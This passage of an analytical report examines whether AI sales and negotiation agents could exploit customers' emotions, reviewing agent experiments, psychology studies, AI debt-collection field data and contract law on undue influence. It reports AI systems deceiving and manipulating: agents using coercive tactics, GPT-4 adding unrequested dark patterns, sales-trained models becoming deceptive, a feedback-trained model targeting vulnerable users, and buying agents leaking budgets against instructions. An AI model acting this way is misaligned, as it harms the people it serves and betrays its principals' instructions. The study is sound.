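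EmoDebt's stated purpose is to make a creditor's agent harder to fool, because a debtor's agent could fake distress to get concessions from one that has learned to be accommodating. But the paper describes the debtors in one place as having no emotional instructions and in another as using seven emotional strategies, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly the experiments tested this defence.

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) comes closer to what Maya faces, because it infers the other side's emotion at every turn. It combines three components that each recommend an emotion to express. One looks up payoffs in a fixed table, one learns from rewards, and one uses a language model to judge what would be psychologically plausible. A coordinator gives more weight to the components that have been more reliable so far. When opponents used pressure tactics in simulated talks about scheduling surgery,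 EmoMAS reached agreement in 50% of cases, compared with 20% for an agent without emotional guidance. In ordinary debt cases, it obtained almost the same terms as without emotional guidance, 14.8 against 14.5 on the researchers' scale.

The researchers also had GPT-5 judge how often the agents used deceptive or coercive tactics in disaster-rescue scenarios with opponents who applied pressure. The rates were 56% to 72% for the two payoff-seeking advisers when they worked alone, 42% to 54% for the one that looks for plausible emotions, and 51% to 65% for EmoMAS. Pursuing payoffs therefore went with more manipulation, but the comparison left out an agent with no emotional guidance, so it can't show whether the optimisation made manipulation more common than it would have been anyway.

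*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a negotiation agent on recorded negotiations between language models, 8,000 in each of four domains. One component learns to choose among 28 emotions, and a small language model learns to express the chosen one in words. The main measure, utility, is how far the agent moved the result towards its target, with zero for a failed negotiation. In debt cases, the agent scored 72.2. Without this training, the same small model scored 8.8 and a larger model scored 5.0.

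Emotion accounts for only part of that jump. The larger model scored 40.6 when it expressed emotions chosen at random. The best version trained without emotions scored 55.0, and with only 20 test cases, the remaining 17-point gap could be due to chance. In the disaster domain, EmoDistill did slightly worse than the untrained small model. Long and colleagues present the system as a way to make agents harder to pressure. They acknowledge that others could use it to build manipulative agents, and say that nobody should use it to manipulate human users.

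All four systems were tested only on other language models. The tests show that software can learn which displays of emotion change another agent's behaviour, but they are not direct evidence that a sales agent can learn to detect Maya's fear and charge her more because of it.

### Angry, happy and frightened buyers

In *Deal Me Maybe* (August 2026), Luca, Singh and Lepri look more directly at whether a buyer's emotion changes the outcome. They had language models negotiate over 350 real products, assigning the buyer and the seller one of six states each (neutral, anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness). They tested all 36 pairs with five models.

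| Buyer's assigned emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average price cut in completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | about 0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 17.4% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 10.1% |

On a quick reading, these results suggest that happy buyers reach agreements and frightened buyers get lower prices. Sellers also lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, by 12.7% of the retail price per round compared with 4.5% for happy buyers, but most angry buyers still rejected the deal.

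The deal rates are very low partly because the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost in half of the negotiations, so no valid deal was possible. Luca and colleagues included these cases to see whether agents would refuse deals that broke their instructions. If nearly all the deals came from the other half, happy buyers closed about 58% of the negotiations where a valid deal was possible, and angry buyers still closed fewer than 1%.

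The price cuts are less reliable than the deal rates because they include only completed deals. Fearful buyers failed to reach a deal in more than 96% of cases, and may have accepted only when the discount was exceptionally large. Multiplying each deal rate by its average price cut gives a rough discount per attempt of 0.6% of the retail price for fearful buyers and almost five times as much, 2.9%, for happy ones.

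Luca and colleagues gave each emotion as an instruction, with a line of advice that seems to have been written for sellers. For fear, the advice was to protect margins and avoid risky concessions, which is odd for a buyer. They got similar deal rates when they repeated the experiment with only the name of the emotion, so the advice does not explain those rates. But a model told to act frightened may behave very differently from a frightened person who needs a car.

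The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by August 2026, and the same model always played both sides. Most importantly for Maya, nobody told the sellers to detect the buyer's emotion or take advantage of it. The experiment shows that assigning an emotion changes how a model negotiates, which matters to anyone building a buying agent, but it doesn't show what a sales agent could gain from a frightened customer.

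### What a weaker agent costs its user

If Maya sends a buying agent to negotiate for her, the dealer's agent may detect less of her fear, but she then depends on how well her agent bargains. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models negotiating with one another over electronics, vehicles and homes, with five budgets. When a weaker model bought from a stronger one, it paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than a strong buyer did. When the weaker model was the seller, it took in 9.5% less on average and 14.1% less in the worst case.

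Two percent of a 10,800-euro car is 216 euros, but the 2% figure may understate the loss on a car. It comes from 39 negotiations that all the compared pairings completed, with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so home prices must largely determine it. If every product counts equally, the strong buyer got an average discount of 6.1% and the two weakest buyers got about 3%. A difference of three percentage points on Maya's car would be over 300 euros.

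The choice of seller model affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer model. Changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when a weak model was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when the same weak model was the seller. A consumer who pays for a better buying agent may therefore gain less than a dealer who pays for a better sales agent, at least with these models, which are all now old.

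Many buying agents also revealed their users' budgets when sellers asked early on, although their instructions told them not to unless necessary. The sellers then aimed for that number, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less, so the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. If Maya told an agent like this that she could spend up to 11,400 euros, the dealer might learn her limit by asking, without having to infer anything.

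### Exploitation nobody asked for

A dealer might get an agent that exploits customers' emotions without ever writing a rule about worried customers or training the agent to use emotions. Giving the agent a goal that exploitation serves can be enough. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises this concern about service agents, which may learn to deceive when a firm trains them to retain customers and sell more.

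An instruction to increase sales or sign-ups can be enough to make an AI model use manipulative tactics. *Deception at Scale* (2025) describes a study by Krauß and colleagues in which GPT-4 built web pages meant to get more purchases or newsletter sign-ups. Nobody asked for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, but every site contained at least one, and GPT-4 gave no warning about any of them. The model had presumably learned them from real shopping sites, where they are common.

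Training can strengthen the tendency. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing became 14.0% more common, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Telling a model not to lie may therefore not prevent deception when training rewards sales. The 14.0% is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common deception was before this training.

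The result most relevant to emotions comes from an experiment that did not involve selling. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom approved of responses that were bad for them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved harmfully only with them.

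A sales agent trained on purchases instead of approval could plausibly learn the same behavior. Suppose a few customers buy when the agent frightens them, while most are put off. Training would discourage frightening everyone, because that would lower sales. But frightening only the customers who respond to it would raise sales, and the agent may be able to identify them from what they write. The dealer would see higher revenue, and the agent would be polite in most of the chats the dealer read. However, the experiment used an old model and invented users, and real purchases are a noisier signal than simulated approval, so 2% may be too few for a real sales agent to learn from.

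The Javo trial is the best evidence against this worry. Javo's training included 190,000 pairs of sales messages from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred message was followed by progress, such as a booking, and the other by the customer stalling or leaving. Such training could reward pressure, yet Javo's rate of banned pressure tactics was 0.01%, as noted earlier, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.2 in the same role.

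Those rates are based on very few messages. The auditors read a random sample of 2,000 conversations with each agent, plus any that monitors or customers had flagged. If about half the messages in a typical conversation came from the agent, 0.01% is roughly one message for Javo and 0.05% is about three for GPT-5.2. The difference could easily be luck, but the low rates are still informative, because if Javo had mistreated 2% of its customers in a way the auditors could recognise, the sample should have contained about 40 such conversations.

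Javo also had safeguards that another dealer's agent might lack. Its training included 34,000 examples of limits to respect, such as not offering discounts that the shop didn't allow, and both agents ran behind filters. Tannenbaum also tested a version trained without those examples. It scored 7.13 on a sales benchmark, compared with 7.01 for the version trained with them, a difference within the margin of error. On a test of following store policy, the version without the examples scored 58 and the version with them scored 73. The original model, before any sales training, had scored 65. So training on sales results alone apparently made the model worse at following rules, while adding the examples made it better than the original, with little or no loss in sales performance.

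The auditors' list of banned tactics would cover the imaginary rival buyer in Version B, but not the true facts about breakdowns in Version C, even if the agent kept repeating them to a frightened customer.

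## What emotional pressure does to people's decisions

A frightened buyer may accept a bad price to get the deal over with, or may leave. Simulations between language models can't show which is more likely, because they don't involve frightened buyers. Psychologists have run the relevant experiments on people, mostly students bargaining over small sums.

Some emotions are caused by the deal, and others people bring to it. The invented rival buyer in Version B causes alarm about the deal. A quarrel at home before the chat causes what psychologists call an incidental emotion, one that has nothing to do with the car. Paying more because of the quarrel is a mistake, but conceding to save a deal that really is about to disappear may be sensible. Maya's fear of losing her job falls in between, because she brought it to the chat but it is a good reason to want this car.

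### Anxious people hurry

The main evidence on anxiety comes from *Can Nervous Nelly Negotiate?* (Brooks and Schweitzer, 2011), which used music and film clips to make people anxious before or during bargaining. In the first experiment, 136 students negotiated in pairs by instant message over the price, warranty and service period of a shipment of phones. Some listened to the theme from *Psycho* on headphones and others to Handel's *Water Music*. The anxious students replied faster (after 15 seconds on average, compared with 18) and made weaker opening offers. In completed deals they earned $7.19, while calm students earned $8.04, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

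The pairs' combined earnings did not change significantly, so what anxious students lost went mostly to their counterparts. People earned $7.99 with an anxious counterpart, versus $7.18 with a calm one, apparently without knowing how the other person felt. A dealer may therefore profit from Maya's anxiety without detecting it, and detection is worth paying for only if it earns the dealer more than anxious buyers already give away.

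The anxious students' loss was between 5% and 6% of what a typical pair earned together. The same share of the 1,400 euros that Maya and the dealer have to divide would be roughly 80 euros, much less than the 300 euros that her weak outside option cost her under an even split. The comparison is crude, though, because losing a job is much more frightening than listening to film music.

The effect can also be brief. In the second experiment, about 150 students watched a video of either climbers falling to their deaths or fish swimming, then negotiated as sellers against a computer program they believed was a person. The anxious students' first offers were about 0.4 standard deviations lower, but Brooks and Schweitzer found no significant differences in later rounds. An agent might have to renew the fear repeatedly, as the agent in Version C does, to keep a customer anxious throughout a sale.

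The evidence on leaving early is harder to interpret. In the third experiment, 179 students played a game in which a pot of $30 shrank by 50 cents a second until one of two players stopped the clock. That player got a quarter of what was left and the other got three quarters. Students who had watched the climbers stopped the clock after 19.2 seconds on average, and those who had watched the fish stopped it after 24.8 seconds. Brooks and Schweitzer count early exit as harmful, but they don't report earnings for this game. A quarter of the pot is worth $5.10 after 19.2 seconds and about $4.40 after 24.8, so stopping early loses money only if the other player would otherwise have stopped first.

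The game also doesn't show that anxious customers walk out of a sale. In the first experiment, people could end the talks for a fixed $4, but only four did. All four were anxious, though that is too few to support a conclusion. Anxious students mostly stayed and settled for less.

This behaviour looks much like a response to time pressure, although both groups had the same ten minutes. Brooks and Schweitzer never varied the deadline, so their experiments can't show how much a real deadline adds to anxiety or how the two interact. That leaves a large gap in the evidence for Maya, who is both anxious and facing a deadline.

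Confidence seems to protect people from the effects of anxiety. In Brooks and Schweitzer's last experiment, 159 students took a made-up test of negotiating ability. Regardless of their answers, some were told that they had scored in the 96th percentile and others in the 47th. Anxiety made the students with the lower score stop the clock sooner but had no such effect on those with the higher score. Brooks and Schweitzer also suggest that a negotiator could deliberately make the other side anxious to win concessions. None of their experiments tested this, so it is an inference that anxiety caused by a seller would affect people in the same way as anxiety they bring to a deal.

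Car buyers may feel more excitement than anxiety. When Brooks and Schweitzer surveyed 185 people at a train station, those who imagined negotiating for a car expected to feel more excited (3.64 on a five-point scale) than anxious (3.27).

### Anger wins concessions, up to a point

An agent can also apply pressure by expressing an emotion. *Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004) describes an experiment in which 128 students in Amsterdam tried to sell phones to a buyer that was really a program. The buyer's offers followed the same schedule for everyone. After some rounds, students read what the buyer supposedly planned to offer next, along with an angry remark, a happy one or none. The best possible deal was worth 760 points. From the first round to the sixth, students lowered their demands by 210 points for an angry buyer, 173 for a neutral one and 122 for a happy one.

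The likely reason is that students used the buyer's anger to estimate the buyer's limit. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), the journal article on these experiments, supports this explanation and reports that the effect disappeared when the buyer was making large concessions anyway. The students also believed the buyer did not know the remarks would be shown to them, so they had little reason to suspect the anger was fake. A customer who knows that the angry messages come from a dealer's software has an obvious reason to doubt it.

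In two studies reported by Rice University (2018), angrier negotiators won larger concessions up to a point, beyond which more intense anger won smaller ones. One study had 226 students negotiate face to face, and the other had 170 people negotiate online.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, pooled 23 results from 2,824 people. Compared with a neutral expression, anger increased the other side's concessions by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.26 after a correction for studies that were probably missing. People with less power than the angry party conceded much more (0.88), while people with more power did not concede more. Each of those two findings rests on only three results, but if they are right, somebody as dependent on a deal as Maya would be among the easiest to push. Anger also badly damaged people's attitudes towards whoever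 expressed it, which should matter more to a car dealer who needs good reviews than to a debt collector.

In replications, the finding that anger wins concessions has held up better than the finding about when it backfires. FORRT's *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, part of an online record of replications, lists one direct repeat of van Kleef's work, which found almost the same pattern and a medium-sized effect. A related 2008 study had reported that people offer less to an angry partner than to a happy one when rejection has few consequences. *Many Labs 5*, a replication project, repeated that study under three protocols and found an effect averaging one ninth of the original size. FORRT's *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* lists two failed replications of the 2008 study and one with mixed results.

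### Sadness, fear and what people will pay

Sadness can make people willing to give up more for the same object. For *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), Lerner, Small and Loewenstein showed 199 people a sad, disgusting or neutral film clip. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they asked the participants to price a set of highlighter pens. Half already had the pens and chose the prices at which they would sell them. The others chose between the pens and various sums of cash, and received what they had picked in one of those choices.

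When choosing between pens and cash, people in a neutral mood valued the pens at $3.70. Sad people valued them about half a standard deviation higher, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Sad people who already owned the pens would sell them for less than owners in a neutral mood would. Lerner and colleagues had predicted both results on the theory that sad people want to change their circumstances, either by acquiring something or by getting rid of something they have. Later research has reproduced the effect of sadness in a new setting.

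Disgust lowered both kinds of price, so two unpleasant emotions had opposite effects on how much money people would give up for the pens. A sales agent that detects only that a customer is unhappy could therefore raise the price for someone whom disgust has made less willing to pay. It is also unclear how well a result about pens worth a few dollars applies to a car, which most people think about for much longer.

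Fear is more relevant to the warranty in Version C. An earlier theory held that fear makes people more pessimistic about risks and anger makes them more optimistic. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman) repeated three of the original experiments with 780 Americans online and confirmed only some of the predictions. If fear makes Maya overestimate the chance of another breakdown, a 900-euro warranty will look like better value to her. The experiments measured how people judged risks, but they didn't test whether people then bought overpriced protection.

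### People who face a machine

*An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan, 2025) is the closest test of an agent that reads a person's emotions and changes its offers in response. In the study, 28 university students each negotiated twice with a small humanoid robot. They had ten minutes to divide 16 pieces of imaginary fruit, which were worth different numbers of points to each side. In one session the robot based its offers on the time left and the student's own offers. In the other it also took into account the student's facial expressions, which it scored using a camera.

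The emotion-aware robot set part of its next demand with this formula:

$$T = U + A^2E - (1-A^2)\,\mu\,\Delta U$$

*T* is how much the robot's next proposal should be worth to it, and *U* is how much its last one was worth. *E* is the emotion score, positive for a happy face and negative for a sad or angry one. *ΔU* measures how far the student has recently conceded, and *μ* sets how strongly the robot responds in kind. *A* measures how closely the student's behaviour has tracked the robot's moves. It determines whether the robot gives more weight to the face or to the offers, partly to guard against students who fake displeasure.

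Because of the sign of *E*, this robot demanded more from people who looked happy and less from people who looked unhappy, which is nearly the opposite of Version A. It did not score fear, because the software had rarely recognised it in pilot sessions.

The emotion-aware robot averaged 73 out of 100 points, compared with 68 for the other version (an effect of 0.51 standard deviations). The students averaged 77 and 79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the two sides valued the fruit differently, a good trade could help both. But when a buyer and a dealer negotiate only the price of a car, every extra euro for the dealer comes from the buyer.

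The improvement may not have come from reading faces, because the emotion-aware version also adjusted its strategy to the type of negotiator it faced and looked for trades that would suit both sides. Students also rated the two versions similarly when asked whether the robot took their emotional state into account. The version that did so scored 6.61 out of 9, and the version that ignored their faces scored 6.29.

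Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, provide stronger evidence that emotional messages from software can change behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that these apps often answer a goodbye with guilt or with a hint of something the user will miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to abandon the app. A subscription service could use similar messages on customers who try to cancel. But software can detect a goodbye much more easily than fear, and people in these experiments gave up time, not money.

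In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues described earlier, a chat agent changed what people chose without using their emotions. An agent doesn't need subliminal messages either. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* cites a meta-analysis in which subliminal advertising had a correlation of only 0.059 with consumer choice, or about a third of one percent of the variance. The commentary argues that open persuasion fitted to the individual, such as flattery or created urgency, is the more credible danger. Maya can read every message in Versions B and C, but both versions may still influence her choice.

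### What happened when AI called debtors

Debt collection offers the best field evidence, because the caller wants money that the other person would rather keep. When AI made the calls, the Chinese lender studied by Choi and colleagues collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance in the first five days than when humans did. Human callers then took over the AI's cases, and the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

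A second comparison covered debts that stayed with the AI. The lender almost always left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers and passed larger ones to humans. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above that line and found that AI had collected 9 percentage points less after about a month and about 5 points less after a year. The gap was larger for borrowers with low credit scores.

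Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a human, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter. In the first call they answered, 21 percentage points fewer promised to pay when the caller was the AI, and 18 points fewer paid that day. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel morally obliged to a machine, so breaking a promise to it is less unpleasant.

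The AI collected less than human callers probably in part because it was less skilled. In autumn 2021 the lender upgraded it, mainly to improve its speech recognition and understanding. The upgrades raised what the AI collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points, a quarter of the 12-point gap. Human callers then collected 3 points less on day six, so the upgrades mainly led borrowers to pay sooner rather than to pay more. A current language model would presumably close more of the gap, unless borrowers care whether the caller is human.

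AI has done better when it offers something people want. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. The AI callers' success rate fell by 80% when they said at the start that they were AI.

Software can also help a creditor without talking to anyone. Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, reproduces the abstract of a Dutch field experiment in which an algorithm chose which debtors to call. This brought in more repayments with fewer calls than when collection officers chose, partly because the algorithm found useful signals in collectors' free-text notes. A dealer's chat logs could contain similar signals. But the algorithm didn't choose which fears to play on, and its success doesn't show that the debtors paid more than they should have.

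### Four links between a feeling and a loss

To harm a customer by exploiting their emotions, an agent must read the customer's emotional state correctly, choose a tactic that suits it, and get a concession, and that concession must leave the customer worse off. The evidence is stronger for some of these four steps than for others.

| Link | Direct evidence from people | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
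| The agent reads the state correctly | Partial. Ratings by a language model tracked reported frustration in staged disputes | That software can detect fear in a short sales chat |
| The tactic fits the state | Very little. The robot of Keskin and colleagues adapted to faces, but eased off when people looked unhappy | That an agent can find what works on a frightened buyer |
| The person concedes | Good in laboratories, for anxiety and for an angry counterpart | That people concede as much to software, and over large sums |
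| The person is worse off | Some. Anxious negotiators earned less in the experiments of Brooks and Schweitzer | How much worse off a customer is than if the agent had not used the emotion |

No published field study appears to test the whole sequence, from inferring a customer's emotions to using them in a sale to the customer's decision and any later regret. To test it, a seller would need to use inferred emotions with a randomly chosen group of customers, ignore them with the rest, and compare what similar people in each group paid and whether they regretted it. Dealers who run sales agents could do this cheaply, but they have little reason to publish the results.

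An agent can fail at each step, and these failures compound. Suppose it recognises 60% of frightened customers, picks a suitable tactic for half of those, and gets a concession from half of that group. Only 15% of frightened customers would then be harmed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strong laboratory effect at one step may have only a small effect on actual sales.

On the other hand, an agent trained on sales results can be profitable without reading feelings correctly, and even a small average gain would add up over thousands of chats. So the missing evidence leaves the size of the harm uncertain, but it isn't a good reason to rule harm out.

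### The case that software presses less

Many people find it hard to disappoint a salesperson who has spent an hour helping them, but refusing software doesn't cause that discomfort. The debt-collection results are consistent with people feeling less obliged to a machine. Maya can also close the chat and compare prices before she answers. For buyers who hate haggling, an agent that states a clear price and doesn't rush them could be better than a showroom.

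This advantage probably depends on customers knowing they are talking to an AI, and BMW Toronto's Quinn never told its customer that it was one. The advantage may also be smaller in sales than in debt collection. Javo turned about as many conversations into sales or leads as human staff did, so shoppers who already want something don't seem to resist an agent much. An agent also doesn't get tired or embarrassed, so it can keep asking long after most salespeople would have stopped.

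Emotion-aware agents might also calm people down. Talks in the staged disputes over the basketball jersey failed far more often when participants reported a lot of frustration, and an agent that detected the frustration early and responded well might have prevented some of those failures. But no agent took part in those disputes, and some participants may have been frustrated because the talks were failing.

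The robot experiment provides a little direct support. With the emotion-aware version, students reached agreement after about 15 offers instead of 19, and they agreed more strongly that the robot cared about their preferences (7.71 out of 9, compared with 6.82). Only this one of the eight questions showed a clear difference, so the result may be due to chance. If the difference is real, dealers' satisfaction surveys could miss exploitation, because students thought the robot cared more about their preferences when it took more points for itself.

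## Undue influence and unconscionability: when a contract can be undone

Suppose Maya regrets the deal a week later and wants to undo it. Several contract law doctrines let an individual undo a particular contract, but she would have to show a court how the dealer got her agreement. If she won, the court would normally cancel the sale, so she would return the car and get her money back. That remedy suits a buyer who never wanted the item, but it suits Maya badly in Version A because she still needs the car and objects only to the price. It works better in Version C, where she could try to cancel the warranty and keep the car.

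In contract law, undue influence is pressure that overcomes a person's free choice. (EU consumer law uses the same phrase for a separate statutory test.) Unconscionability is, roughly, taking unfair advantage of someone who is badly placed to protect their interests. Duress, an older doctrine, is unlikely to help Maya because it requires an illegitimate threat, and the agent doesn't threaten her in any of the three versions.

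### Seven signs of pressure in a midnight chat

The best-known American account of undue influence is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment. According to his complaint, they said they were trying to help him, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned immediately. He resigned. A court dismissed the criminal charges the next month, and he sued to get his job back.

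The court rejected his claims of duress, fraud and mistake but let the claim of undue influence go ahead. It ruled that his story, if true, could justify undoing the resignation, but didn't decide whether the story was true.

The court defined undue influence as persuasion "which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It involves excessive pressure on a weakened person. The weakness can be temporary, and exhaustion or emotional anguish may be enough. Heavy pressure can make up for slight weakness, and vice versa. California's statute covers taking "grossly oppressive and unfair advantage of another's necessities or distress", and Maya is at least in that kind of trouble.

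To recognise excessive pressure, the court listed seven signs and said that several of them together may be enough. Here is how they fit Maya's chat:

| Sign | A: withheld discount | B: invented rival | C: repeated warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Unusual place | No | No | No |
| Insistence on finishing at once | No | Yes | Partly |
| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | No | Yes | Partly |
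| Several persuaders against one person | No | No | No |
| No adviser on the weaker side | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statements that there is no time to consult one | No | Partly | No |

The late hour matters less than it seems to, because Maya opened the chat herself and an agent that answers at midnight is mostly a convenience. It would count for more if the agent had messaged her first. In one case the court cited, a broker and four other people came to a landowner's house at 1 a.m., woke her, and told her that an airport deal would collapse unless she signed a commission agreement on the spot. The place is also less unusual than it may have been in 1966, since people now close deals from home every day.

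An AI agent doesn't tire, so it might wear a customer down as effectively as several salespeople taking turns. The court also didn't treat having more than one persuader as essential. It cited a hospital patient, in a cast and in pain, who signed away her injury claims to end the interview after one visitor had spent two hours persuading her. Unlike the patient, though, Maya can leave by closing the window.

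Maya's lack of an adviser can't count for much by itself, because most people who shop online don't have one either, and she can send the offer to a friend or ask another chatbot about it. It would be more serious if the agent told her that she had no time to ask anyone. The false deadline in Version B comes close to this, though if she is chatting just after midnight and the rival is due at five in the afternoon, she has most of a day to ask someone.

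None of the signs on the list covers emotion inference, but an older case that the court discussed comes close. In *Moore v. Moore*, four relatives approached a pregnant widow a day or two after her husband's funeral and persuaded her to give up her share of his estate. The business could have waited for weeks, and the only reason the judges could see for the hurry was that she would be more likely to agree while she was still in shock. An agent that detects fear and chooses that moment to offer a warranty is doing something similar, although the widow's loss and grief were far greater than anything in Maya's case.

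*Odorizzi* also protects ordinary selling. A woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it just because the saleswoman used every trick she had, and a man who buys desert land on a glowing forecast of the city's growth can't undo the purchase either. The court added that nobody could have complained if the superintendent had seen Odorizzi in office hours, explained the choice and let him think about it overnight with a lawyer's help. A dealer could therefore remove most of the signs of undue influence by having its agent suggest that the customer wait overnight, even if the agent still withheld Maya's discount the next morning.

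### Whether a chatbot can gain the necessary influence

English courts pay more attention to the relationship between the parties. The leading decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which dealt with eight cases in which wives had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a bulletin updated after a Supreme Court decision in June of that year, still lists it among the main authorities.

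A person proves *actual* undue influence by showing overt improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. *Presumed* undue influence arises from a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another, and it needs no particular act of persuasion. The person complaining must prove that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or came under that party's control, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. If the other party can't then give a satisfactory one, the court will normally infer that it abused its influence.

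The law presumes influence in some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient. The examples do not include a shop and its customers, and even the relationship between a bank and its customer does not normally qualify. But Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, accepted that no list could be complete. The question is how much trust one person actually placed in the other.

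*The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) points out that courts have generally applied the doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans, and that AI is not sentient. This may be less of an obstacle to applying the doctrine to software than it sounds. Maya's trust would be real even if the software felt nothing, and the dealer would profit from it. It is hard to see why a program could not gain influence on a company's behalf as a charming employee can.

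Developers can also cultivate such trust. Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) warns that human names, faces and personalities may lead people to trust chatbots more and imagine a close relationship with them. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* argues that AI systems marketed as advisers, therapists and companions encourage the kind of dependence that has traditionally justified fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty owed by people such as trustees.

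A single chat with a dealer's agent is unlikely to amount to undue influence. Maya knows the agent is there to sell cars, and she hasn't asked it to look after her affairs. A stronger case would be an assistant that has managed someone's budget for a year and then recommends a car because the dealer pays a commission to the company behind it. By then, the user might well have stopped checking its advice.

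Even so, a court would presume undue influence only if the purchase called for an explanation. Lord Nicholls remarked that the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. A woman who needs a car and buys one near the market price has done nothing that calls for an explanation, and neither has someone who buys a warranty after her last car broke down.

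Maya might still be able to undo the contract under English law. Exploiting a vulnerable person can count as undue influence even without a relationship of trust, and she wouldn't have to prove that the deal was bad for her. But she would have to prove the undue influence without any presumption in her favour.

### Unconscionable bargains in the United States and Australia

American courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, and they usually look for two kinds of unfairness. *Procedural* unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract, such as whether terms were hidden or one party had no real choice. *Substantive* unconscionability concerns the result, such as a grossly excessive price. Most courts require some of each, and many accept less of one if there is more of the other.

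*Jones v. Star Credit Corp.*, a New York case from 1969, gives an idea of what counts as an excessive price. A door-to-door salesman had sold a freezer worth about $300 to people on welfare for $900, or $1,234.80 with credit charges, insurance and tax. The court reduced what they owed to the $619.88 they had already paid. This remedy would suit Maya much better than cancelling the sale, but her overcharge is much smaller. If calm buyers pay 10,800 euros and she pays 11,400, she pays less than 6% extra, while the freezer's price was about three times its value before credit charges.

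In Version A, Maya's limit also keeps the overcharge from getting much bigger, so even a detector that read her perfectly could not push the price high enough to shock a judge.

The warranty differs from the freezer because any warranty has to cost more than the average repair bill for the seller to cover its costs, and the buyer also pays for certainty. If the covered repairs would cost 300 euros on average, the warranty's 900-euro price would be three times that, the same ratio as for the freezer, but a court would learn more from what other sellers charge for the same cover. Maya has no case on price if they usually charge 800 euros, but she may have one if they usually charge 350.

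In Australia, the central idea is "special disadvantage". Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* describes the leading case, from 1983. Mr and Mrs Amadio, Italian migrants in their seventies with limited English, gave a bank a mortgage to guarantee the debts of their son's company. They believed their son when he told them they were risking about $50,000 for six months, but the guarantee had no limit on the amount or the time. The bank's manager got their signatures without explaining the document, and the bank later demanded almost $240,000.

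The High Court released them from the guarantee. Justice Deane said the weaker party must have a special disability that removes any reasonable degree of equality between the parties, and that the disability must be "sufficiently evident" to the stronger party. The stronger party must then show that the deal was fair, just and reasonable.

Emotion inference could help a customer, because a log entry labelling her "afraid" is evidence that her state was apparent, if a court treats the software's inference as the dealer's knowledge. Deliberate ignorance may not protect the dealer. In *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd & Ors* (2022), the High Court of Australia sided with a borrower, and one judge described the lenders' system for not learning about borrowers' circumstances as wilful blindness, according to Ashurst's *The High Court's latest word on unconscionable conduct*.

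It is harder to show that Maya's disadvantage is "special". Courts have long counted financial need as a possible disadvantage, but only where it affects a person's ability to look after their own interests. Maya needs a car by Monday and has few alternatives, but she knows this, and her judgment may be sound.

Australian Contract Law's *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* describes the case that most weakens a consumer's claim of unconscionability. Mr and Mrs Roberts had to sell their fish shop, largely because their daughter was ill. Their buyer would go ahead only if the landlords renewed the lease, and the landlords would renew it only if the couple dropped their legal claims against them. The landlords knew about the illness and the strain it caused. The trial judge called this a grossly unfair exploitation of the couple's vulnerability, but the appeal court disagreed, and in 2003 the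 High Court upheld the appeal court's decision by four votes to one.

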